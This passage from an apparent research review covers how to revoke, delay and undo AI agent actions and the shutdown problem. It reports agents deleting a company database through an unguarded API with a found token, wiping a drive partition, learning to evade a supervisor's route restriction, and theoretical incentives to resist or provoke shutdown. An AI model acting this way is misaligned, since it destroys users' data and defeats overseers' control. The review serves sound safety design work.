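The ledger and the providers keep separate logs, so there is no single moment when everything stops. A payment can go through after the root has been retired but before the bank's fence is in place. The protocol allows for this but requires a receipt showing that the bank accepted the payment before the fence was in place.

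Messages in transit need a separate check because two providers can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message between them is still on its way. This happens when one reports just after sending the message and the other reports just before receiving it. Comparing the numbers of messages sent and received would also be unreliable, since a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out, so each message has its own identifier.

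The verifier returns "not quiescent" if it finds live work, such as an open job or a message without an outcome. If it finds none but some evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". Neither verdict can change to "quiescent" without new evidence, however long the verifier waits.

Some providers can never support a positive verdict. Suppose a provider does not let anyone list its pending jobs and offers no fence. It may have nothing left to do, or it may have a delayed callback that will make a payment at midnight. Both cases look the same from outside, so no verifier could reliably tell them apart. The customer cannot work around this, because only the provider can supply the missing job list or fence.

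### A worker with two roots

Retiring the root and cutting off every agent below it would be simpler, but it stops too much when tasks share agents. In Zhu and Wang's example, the remote worker draws its authority from two roots, A and B. If the owner of A withdraws, shutting down the worker would also end its work for B, which nobody wanted to stop. But if the worker is left alone, it could finish A's jobs and present them as B's.

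The protocol therefore records which authority each job is using and which others would be sufficient. If authority A is withdrawn, a job that started under it may continue only if another authority, B, independently authorizes the same remaining operation. The ledger then switches the job from A to B in a single step, without widening what the job may do. If a job needs approval from both A and B, withdrawing A ends it.

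Zhu and Wang tested a reference program on 17 cases, and all 17 had the outcome the researchers had registered. In the most informative cases, a worker had already scheduled an effect when the attempt to stop it began. Cancellation alone did not prevent the effect in either of two cases, although the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. Retiring the root without a fence did not prevent it either. Retiring the root and installing a fence blocked the same effect both times. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 traces the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes.

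These results show that the program follows its own rules, but they are weak evidence about real providers. The tests used no network, real credentials or real payments, and each "effect" was an entry in a local ledger. Names such as MCP and A2A stood for types of service. To use the protocol, a payment company would have to account for its pending jobs, install fences on request and sign receipts, and the tests did not measure how many companies could or would do so.

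### Which agents should lose authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, consider a narrower problem. When one agent withdraws a delegation, which other agents should lose their authority? The researchers treat delegations as a network of arrows that starts at one or more roots. They assume that an agent is authorized as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. Then:

agents that lose authority = agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents still reachable after it.

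Suppose agents A and B both delegate to C, which delegates to D. If A withdraws, C and D keep their authority through B, so a system that cuts off everything below A's delegation would wrongly stop both. A system can also stop too few agents when a chain crosses between companies. If C gets its authority only from A, and D belongs to another company, a system that covers only A and C's company will stop C but leave D running.

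Liu and colleagues replayed delegations recorded from LangGraph workflows. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, their rule always preserved the agent, while cutting off all descendants always stopped it. This evidence is weaker than 320 cases would normally provide, because the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and the result follows from the definitions. How often agents are shared matters more. At least one agent had several parents in 13 of the 25 combinations, but the workflows were built for the study. In code from 28 public applications, the researchers found steps with several parents in 31 of 47 workflow graphs, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

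A system that checks simultaneous withdrawals one at a time can leave an agent active without authority. If C's only sources of authority are A and B, and both withdraw, the system will find each time that C still has authority from the other. In randomly generated networks, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases. The mistake is most likely in an emergency, when operators revoke many delegations together.

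VERA's rule does not fit tasks that need several approvals at once, and Liu and colleagues leave open how a revocation reaches the services that must enforce it. The rule also identifies agents but not the jobs they have already sent elsewhere. The quiescence protocol tries to account for those jobs.

### Permissions that end with a step

Withdrawing authority is easier if less of it is outstanding. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a monitor that gives coding agents temporary permissions and withdraws those permissions when the relevant part of the task is finished. In one example, an agent has to change how a program handles timeouts. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, and requests access to a second file when it needs to make an edit there. The monitor grants access and withdraws it once the tests pass. The second file's name remains in the agent's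 conversation, but the agent can no longer open the file. The agent cannot regain access just by giving a new reason, because a new grant needs a trusted event such as a person's approval.

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse a closed permission. A comparison system that granted the same permissions at the same moments, but never closed them, allowed all ten. Both systems completed the tasks equally well. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the comparison isolates the effect of closing permissions. If several calls can run at once, a call the monitor has already allowed may take effect after the permission closes, unless the system checks again immediately before the effect.

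Santos-Grueiro develops that final check in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the paper that defined the commit boundary. Often one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. The approval service can then issue a single-use reservation for one exact effect, which expires after a set time. The second service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change, so an agent cannot use it for a different payment or to make the same payment twice.

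The paper tested this with three models, GPT, Fable and Sonnet, which fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the results. In some runs, they silently lost permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the state of the software let through all 12 unauthorized publications, while the protected service let through none. In 11 of 12 such runs with protection, the agents instead published to a test area, for which they had separate permission. The instructions had named this fallback, but the result still shows that withdrawing one permission need not end the whole task.

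These designs complement each other. VERA works out which agents lose authority, temporary permissions leave less authority to withdraw, and the check at the commit boundary decides on effects one at a time. Only the quiescence protocol tries to establish that a task will have no further effects.

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, give another reason to check authority where the effect happens. They imagine a delivery company whose agents need a fresh route for every trip, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Over time, some agents learn to keep old routes, and others learn to repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, vehicles still enter the region, although every agent has stayed within its role. The supervisor could still close the region if every dispatch had to pass a check for current authorization.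 The example is hypothetical, but the risk is plausible for any restriction that works by withholding something agents can learn to do without.

### Authority that lapses by itself

All these methods work only if the withdrawal reaches the place where the agent acts. A lease avoids this requirement because it lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. The person in charge of an agent can withdraw its authority by stopping the renewals, even if nobody can reach the agent.

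The simplest way to make delegated authority revocable is to give the agent a short-lived token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent must request a new one. If someone has revoked the agent's authority, the request fails.

Delegation can undermine the time limit that a lease sets. Suppose an orchestrator gives a sub-agent a new five-minute lease just before its own five-minute lease ends, and the sub-agent later does the same for a helper. The helper could then be active almost 15 minutes after the orchestrator's lease was last renewed. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, prevents this by requiring a delegated token to expire no later than its parent token.

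Deochake uses heartbeats, short signed messages that a parent agent sends at regular intervals. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to each request, and the receiving service checks the signature with a stored key and the age with its own clock. The service does not have to contact any other system, so a network failure cannot keep an old credential valid. When Deochake repeated the test with the killed orchestrator, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed.

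Heartbeats show only that the parent is still running, not that a person wants the task to continue. An orchestrator that has gone wrong can keep sending them until someone notices and shuts it down. An attacker who steals its signing key can send them even after the shutdown. The design also assumes that each agent has one parent, so a worker that serves two tasks would need a separate credential for each.

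Some systems use heartbeats in the opposite direction, to detect agents that have failed. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), an agent reports to a server, which marks it as unreachable after 2.5 reporting intervals of silence, long enough to allow for one lost message and some delay. This status helps people notice a problem, but it does not by itself remove the agent's permissions.

### Exposure and renewal load

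The longest time an agent can remain dangerous after losing contact follows from three quantities. Suppose it renews its lease an instant before contact is lost. The lease then runs for its full length, L. If the clock of the service that checks it is slow by up to ε, the service may accept requests for that much longer. A request accepted at the last moment may take a further time D to finish. Therefore:

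longest exposure = L + ε + D.

With a five-minute lease, a clock error of one second and operations that take up to 30 seconds, the exposure is 300 + 1 + 30 = 331 seconds. Shortening the lease reduces the exposure, but even a lease of almost zero length would leave 31 seconds.

Shorter leases also mean more renewals. If N agents each renew once per lease:

renewals per second = N ÷ L.

If 1,000 agents each renew a five-minute lease as it expires, the system handles 1,000 ÷ 300, or about 3.3, renewals a second. Renewing halfway through each lease, to leave time for another attempt, doubles that rate.

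Deochake's recommended settings accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old and send a new one every 10 seconds. Because the system measures age in whole intervals, it may accept a heartbeat for up to another 10 seconds. A clock error of one second brings the limit to 41 seconds, and D must be added because an accepted request may still be running. For 1,000 sub-agents, these settings require 100 heartbeats, or about 17 kilobytes, a second, which is trivial for most networks.

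A fast agent can do a lot of damage before a time limit expires. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates how many operations an agent can perform after a revocation by multiplying the lease length by the agent's speed. At 100 operations a second, a 60-second lease allows 6,000. Even if a revocation order arrives in five seconds, the agent can perform 500 operations first. Parakhin proposes giving each permission a budget instead, such as 50 operations, after which the agent must ask for a new one. The agent can then perform at most 50 operations after a revocation, however fast it works. The paper's simulations match these figures exactly, as expected, since they follow from the same arithmetic. A budget has no time limit, so a slow agent could hold an unused permission for weeks, and it makes sense to combine a budget with a lease.

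### When the renewal service fails

An agent with leased authority stops when nobody renews the lease. If the renewal service breaks down, legitimate agents stop too, because the services they use reject expired leases whether the cause is an outage or a revocation.

The table shows how a 20-minute outage affects 1,000 agents that are all doing legitimate work, assuming that agents renew only when their leases end, that the end times are evenly spread, and that agents resume as soon as the service returns. The exposure column uses the same values for ε and D as above.

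| Lease length | Longest exposure | Renewals per second | Work lost in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 minute 1 second | 33.3 | 19,750 agent-minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 31 seconds | 3.3 | 17,500 agent-minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 31 seconds | 0.3 | About 3,300 agent-minutes |

The outage could lose at most 20,000 agent-minutes of work, so five-minute leases lose nearly as much as 30-second ones. With one-hour leases, the outage doesn't affect two-thirds of the agents, but an agent that should have stopped could continue for an hour. When the service returns, every agent with an expired lease may try to renew at the same time. With five-minute leases, the service could receive 1,000 requests at once, when it normally handles about three a second.

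Occasional lost messages do much less harm than an outage, which blocks every heartbeat in a row. When 10% of heartbeats were lost at random in Deochake's simulation, services that accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old rejected 0.15% of legitimate requests, and services with a 10-second limit rejected 1.11%. A parent can prepare for a planned interruption by issuing heartbeats in advance, but these remain usable if someone shuts the parent down in the meantime, so the authority it passed on takes longer to expire.

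Asking a person to approve every renewal would mean frequent requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such requests tire people and encourage them to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. The paper also notes that a token's lifetime rarely matches the task's, so the token can remain valid after the work is finished or expire in the middle of it.

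### The payment run

In the example of the 40 suppliers, the root authorization is the finance manager's instruction to pay the list. Suppose the company's gate is holding the last ten transfers when the manager retires the root at 2:11. The orchestrator and sub-agents can no longer get new permissions, and the gate refuses the ten transfers. The payment service installs a fence that will refuse the 18 queued payments at five o'clock. Any sub-agent that also checks bank details for payroll can continue that work under the payroll department's authority.

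The verifier can return "quiescent" even though the 12 payments have already settled, because the verdict covers only what the retired authorization can still do. If the payment service does not confirm its fence, the verdict is "indeterminate". The manager then knows that queued payments may still go out and has nearly three hours to phone the service.

Five-minute leases on the sub-agents would do little to stop the 18 queued payments if the payment service checks a lease only when it accepts an instruction, because it would already have accepted them. For a payment accepted at two o'clock, D is three hours, so cutting the lease from five minutes to 30 seconds would barely change the total.

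The service could check again at five o'clock, but if it checked the sub-agents' leases, it would refuse 18 legitimate payments on an ordinary day. The sub-agents finish at about ten past two, and their leases lapse minutes later. The queued payments need an authorization that outlasts the agents that created them. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which a long-lived delegation cannot carry out actions and can only issue short-lived permissions for each round of work. The payment service would request a fresh permission at five o'clock, and the manager could block it by withdrawing the long-lived delegation before then. If the system that issues these permissions were down at five, honest suppliers would have to wait for their money.

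## Undoing or delaying what an agent does

People can often undo what an AI agent has done, unlike a detonation, because much of its work consists of changes to records. After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company suffered a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS could no longer see its backups either, but its hosting company, Railway, recovered all the data, as Railway employee Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

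Recovery sometimes fails. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

### Restoration and compensation

Undoing an effect can mean restoring a saved state, such as an earlier copy of a file. Where that is impossible, someone may still be able to compensate by taking a new action that offsets the earlier one. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime, and both the charge and the refund stay on the statement. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary applications, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification.

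Neither method fully works once other people have seen or relied on an effect. Deleting a public post does not make its readers forget it, and cancelling an order does not give the supplier back the week spent preparing the order.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
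- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet the first condition and neither of the others.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | Condition | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Viewing the edits selected for the next version of a program | Act |
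| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Saving a new version in a local code repository | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete later | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
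| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a document to people outside the company | Never act without a person's authorization |

A conventional program without an AI model assigns the class before the agent acts. It looks up the tool in a registry of 536 tools and checks the details of the request, because the same tool can be harmless with one instruction and destructive with another. It assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognize. The class also depends on the circumstances. For example, editing a private file can count as R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved a copy. If the save fails, the edit returns to its original class.

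In the registry, 62% of tools are in R0 and 21% are in R4. Only 18 tools, or 3%, are in R2, so most of the tools that change anything are either irreversible or close to it. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them. Of the calls that Anthropic classified, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

### Testing the classifier

The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived those answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows its rules but not that the rules are right.

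A review of 150 tools gives more reason for doubt. Sufi rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were in a higher class and six were in a lower one. Some of the disagreement came from unclear definitions, such as whether an automatic notification to a colleague counts as disclosure. Even so, a company that used the registry as it stands would probably let agents do some things that a cautious reviewer would not allow.

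The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the classifier would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, an attacker's planted instruction had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. A version of the classifier that also tracks what the agent has read would have asked before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which asks before every action that changes something, would have caught 18. The difference came entirely from the classifier treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the classifier would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions.

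### When an undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi's most useful experiments tested undoing an agent's actions. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work.

In one database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action destroyed the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that checked only for that state would have counted the undo as a success. In the version-control program Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit ran after a colleague had made another one. It removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

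Simple precautions prevented these losses. A guard can block the restoration of anything that has changed since the agent's action, which protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. It worked when the agent's and colleague's edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

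These small tests used invented files and do not measure how often an undo destroys later work. But there often seems to be time for later work to accumulate before an error is noticed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, errors became evident a median of 17 steps after their root cause. By then, the agent and people may have built on the mistake.

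Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording everything each task reads and writes. To undo a failed task, the system would reverse that task's changes and those of any later task that had read them, while unrelated work continued. This would avoid the losses above, but only where outside services agree to track changes in the same way, and most do not yet.

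### Sagas

A task with many steps needs a plan for undoing them in order. Databases normally treat a transaction as all or nothing, so if any part fails, the database discards the rest. A transaction that lasts for hours can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into short ones that each take effect separately. Every step has a compensating action. If a saga of steps T₁ to Tₙ fails after step Tₖ, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

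T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, then Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensations amend the partial work. However, other people can see and use the intermediate results before the saga finishes.

The payment to each of the 40 suppliers can be a saga:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Approve the invoice in the accounts | Withdraw the approval |
| Send the instruction to the payment service | Cancel the instruction |
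| Settle the payment | Ask the receiving bank to return the money |

Suppose every invoice is for $5,000, so the run is worth $200,000. When the finance manager stops it at 2:11, the gate is still holding ten payments. They have completed only the first step, so the company withdraws the approvals and $50,000 never leaves. Another 18 instructions, worth $90,000, have gone to the payment service, which can cancel them until five o'clock. The remaining 12 payments, worth $60,000, have settled. If the banks recover five of these, the company gets back $25,000 and loses $35,000.

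The last compensation is much weaker than the other two because it is a request the bank can refuse. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a settled payment of this kind is R3 at best. A well-designed saga therefore puts the steps that are hardest to reverse at the end, after every check that could fail.

Agents choose their steps as they go, so nobody can write the whole saga in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead pairs tools with compensating tools. After a failure, the system has to find the inputs that each compensating call needs, such as the number of the booking to cancel. A developer can also tell the model to recover, but the model then has to infer those inputs from the conversation.

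### When a compensation fails

A saga's guarantee depends on the compensations working. Suppose the payment service confirms 15 of the 18 cancellations, but the other three requests end in a network error. The manager cannot conclude that those three cancellations failed, because an error message does not prove that a request had no effect (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026).

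The company can query the payment service, wait for a clearer answer, or hand the case to a person. It can also repeat the request if the service recognizes repeats, usually because both attempts carry the same identifier. Otherwise, repeating a compensation can cause a new error, such as a second refund.

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) measured the value of waiting in a simulated shop whose payment records temporarily disagree. A rule that waited for an authoritative result before doing anything irreversible made exactly the right decision in 85.4% of cases. A rule that shipped the goods at the first sign of payment was exactly right in 65.7%, and in about two-thirds of all cases it acted irreversibly before the payment's outcome existed. But the waiting rule was never exactly right when the result arrived after the shipping deadline.

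Staff can query the service and try again until the manager's deadline of five o'clock. If any of the three payments settles, the company can no longer cancel it and has to ask the bank for the money. The company therefore needs a list of unresolved payments and a person responsible for each. An "undo" button that reported success after 15 cancellations would hide the three unresolved payments. *Task-State Governance* proposes a screen that previews what an undo will restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse.

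### Rollback in the five-plane architecture

Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes rollback a standard command of the system that runs the agent. One component, the reasoning plane, evaluates each proposed action, and four others enforce its decision over the network, identities, devices and data. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, refer the decision to someone else, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll back.

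To roll back an agent, a system needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's earlier state) and a list of every outside effect the agent has had since then. The system restores the checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each effect. Both steps are necessary because restoring only the agent's memory could erase its record of a payment and lead it to pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists repeated irreversible actions after a restart as a known failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

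Tallam acknowledges three unsolved problems. Some effects have no compensating action, so the design requires explicit authorization before an agent causes them. Checkpoints take more time and storage when the agent is working from more text. When several agents change the same data, one agent's rollback can interfere with another's work, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Tallam's reference program implements only the core of the decision-making component, so its good results are not evidence that rollback works in practice.

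Compensation also needs authority. The finance manager has retired the authorization behind the payment run, so a fence might block the agents' cancellations along with their payments. Under Tallam's design, a policy that permits an action also implicitly permits its compensation. *Agent libOS* (2026) would require separate authorization for the compensation. Separate authorization is better for refunds, because an attacker can steal money by triggering a false one. Cancelling a queued payment only keeps money in the account, so implicitly permitting it is much less risky.

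### Moving the commit point

Delaying an effect is often easier than reversing it. A holding period, a fixed wait between a request and its effect, adds to the time left in the time budget.

Railway already had a hold on some deletions when the agent deleted PocketOS's database. Anyone who deleted a storage volume through the company's website had 48 hours to cancel. But the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and sent its request through Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab says that Railway now applies the 48-hour delay there as well. A hold, like a gate, protects only the routes it covers. It may also save the data without preventing an outage, if the database goes offline as soon as someone requests its deletion.

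Settlement windows, such as the payment service's wait until five o'clock, have the same effect as a hold, even if the service chose the time for its own convenience.

An important design choice is whether an action goes ahead or is cancelled when nobody responds. Railway's deletions and the queued payments go ahead unless someone objects. In the try-confirm-cancel pattern, which Mraz and colleagues recommend for services that agents use, the agent first makes a tentative reservation. The reservation takes effect only after a separate confirmation and can expire if none arrives. Khan's gate and the system in *Right to History* (2026) reject an action if nobody answers the approval request in time. Cancelling by default protects better against errors that nobody notices, but it also cancels legitimate work when the person responsible is on holiday.

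### How long to wait

The benefit of a hold depends on how quickly people notice errors. Let F(t) be the share of errors that someone notices within a time t, and let r be the time needed to decide, transmit the order and enforce it. A hold of length H then catches:

share caught = F(H − r).

Suppose 10% of a company's payment errors can't be noticed until the money arrives. Staff notice half of the other 90% within four hours, half of the remainder in the next four, and so on. If r is only a few minutes and can be ignored, the share caught is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5^(H/4)), with H in hours.

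| Hold | Errors caught | Gain per extra hour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% | 14 |
| 4 hours | 45% | 10 |
| 8 hours | 68% | 6 |
| 24 hours | 89% | 1.3 |
| 48 hours | 90% | 0.06 |

The first day of a hold catches 89% of the errors, and the second adds little more than one percentage point. No hold can catch more than 90%, and every extra hour also delays the correct payments.

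Programmers build on software packages that other people publish, and automated tools often install new versions within hours. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can use this to spread malicious code. Many tools can now enforce a "cooldown", ignoring any release younger than a set age. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that the update tool Renovate introduced a similar wait in 2019 because the package registry npm let publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it.

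*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examined 41 malicious releases, which had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them (88%), and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40 (98%). Since the longest known exposure was two and a half days, three days would have worked as well as seven. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for its update tool, Dependabot, as Willison noted in *dependency-cooldowns* (2026).

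The gain levels off here too, but later than the median suggests. If half the remaining malicious releases had disappeared every 3.1 hours, a one-day hold would have missed fewer than one of the 41. It missed five, because a few releases lasted much longer. Anyone choosing the length of a hold therefore needs to know how long the longest-lasting releases stay up, as well as the typical one.

Other samples give lower figures. Eight of the ten attacks that security engineer William Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). A 14-day wait would have stopped nine. Both samples probably make cooldowns look more effective than they are, because they include only attacks that were discovered.

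*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that such figures cannot predict what would happen if everyone waited. Attacks might then take longer to discover, because nobody would be running the new release. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that cautious users rely on less cautious ones to get hacked first. Both objections are weaker the more attacks security companies can find by inspecting new releases, which they can do without waiting for victims.

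A company's private payments have no early adopters who might discover a problem first, so during a hold, staff can detect a bad payment only from the documents, an automatic check or an outside warning. If the evidence appears only after the money has arrived, holding the payment for a week just delays the loss.

### Releasing a little at a time

Staged release deals with errors that show up only in use. The agent acts on a small part of the task, waits for a reaction and then continues. Suppose an agent has written to 1,000 customers with the wrong price, and each recipient has a 10% chance of complaining within a day. If the agent sends only 20 e-mails on the first day and the customers react independently, the chance of at least one complaint is:

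1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

With 50 e-mails it is 99.5%, so sending more on the first day would gain almost nothing. The company would probably have to apologize to 50 customers instead of 1,000.

This works only if the people affected are likely to complain. If the finance manager's company had sent one payment first and waited a day, the thief who received it would have said nothing, and the other 39 payments would have followed. The company would have needed to call the real supplier, using a phone number that did not come from the fraudulent list, and ask whether the money had arrived.

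## Whether the agent accepts being stopped

A missile has no stake in its mission, so when it is ordered to turn away, it either turns or malfunctions. An AI agent that has learned to finish tasks may instead treat an order to stop as an obstacle. A gate at the commit point blocks an agent's actions whatever its goals are. Han and Boyle distinguish this kind of enforcement from incentives, which affect only whether an agent is willing to comply. Willingness still matters if the gate has gaps, because an agent that works against its overseers is more likely to find them.

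### Why a goal can turn a stop into an obstacle

Suppose training rewarded the payment agent for every supplier it paid, and the finance manager's order to stop arrives after it has sent 30 of its 40 payments. The agent scores 30 if it stops and 40 if it carries on, so it will carry on if it picks the higher score. It doesn't need to fear death or want to survive to do this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point when he says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

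Mathematical results suggest that the incentive to avoid shutdown is common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into permanent shutdown. Only the rooms lead to further choices. If someone assigned rewards to these places at random, the highest reward would usually be in a room.

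Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice there, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting makes shutdown no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Each additional state of this kind allows another swap, so the reward functions that favor shutdown become a smaller share of the total.

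The argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this implausible because models generalize. A model that has learned not to steal will usually not steal something it has never seen before, and a model that has learned to honor stop requests may honor an unfamiliar one. An agent can also have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on might serve one goal while damaging another. The theorems therefore give a reason to look for the incentive, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model acts on it.

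### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted agents to have what they called corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating their overseers. Under their definition, a corrigible agent also tends to repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, and makes sure that people can still correct any new agents it creates.

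They studied a small part of this, which they called the shutdown problem. An agent maximizes utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is according to its goals, and programmers can press a button to stop it. The task is to design the utility function so that:

- the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent the press;
- it has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
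- it creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- it otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Designers can reward an agent for shutting down when someone presses its stop button, but depending on its size, the reward can give the agent a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its task and a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7 on average and would give up as many as 3 to make sure nobody presses. If shutting down earns 15, it expects 12.5 and can gain another 2.5 by making sure somebody does. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that gains from being stopped might do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

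The incentives cancel only if shutting down is worth exactly 10, and that figure changes as the work goes well or badly.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a way to keep the two outcomes equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent receives a correction after a press:

utility after a press = shutdown score + expected task score without a press − expected shutdown score with one.

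The correction compensates the agent for the work it will not finish and takes away what it expects to gain from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It will not give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent's remaining actions cannot change the correction, so it does best by shutting down properly. The proof assumes that the programmers can already define a good shutdown and that the agent can calculate these expectations.

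Utility indifference fails the condition about other agents. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and adding a working stop command would take one extra minute. The agent will leave it out, because the correction compensates for the loss in its shutdown score from machines that ignore the button. An orchestrator with this utility function would likewise have no reason to start sub-agents that someone can stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by defining an agent as corrigible only if every sub-agent it starts satisfies the same conditions in all later rounds.

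A stranger failure is that an agent doing a real task might get itself shut down after every disappointing result. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it arranges for its own button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it behaves as if pressing the button could prevent tails.

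Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but they considered the problem of other agents harder. Armstrong's original version avoids the problem of other agents, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and therefore take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution that met all five conditions.

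The meaning of "shut down" can be unclear. An agent in charge of cranes could endanger people nearby if it froze at once, but if it first dismantled a half-finished building, parts of the agent could keep running for days.

### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that does not compare long and short runs. He proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably try to prevent or cause its stop button being pressed, depending on whether it prefers what it expects without a press or with one. An agent with neither preference would have no reason to interfere.

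Thornley's condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run to its end. For example, a POST agent prefers making ten correct payments in an hour to making five in an hour, but it has no preference between making five in one hour and ten in two.

Lacking a preference between a short run and a long one differs from being indifferent between them. If an agent is exactly indifferent, a small bonus for the long run makes the agent prefer it, which is why utility indifference needs constant correction. An agent that lacks a preference still lacks one after the bonus, much as a person who cannot choose between two careers may remain undecided when one offers an extra $100 a year.

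Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small games on a grid, as Thorstad describes. The agents collect coins and can sometimes make the game last longer. The training pays less to an agent that keeps choosing the same length, which encourages it to choose at random. The researchers measure this with

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

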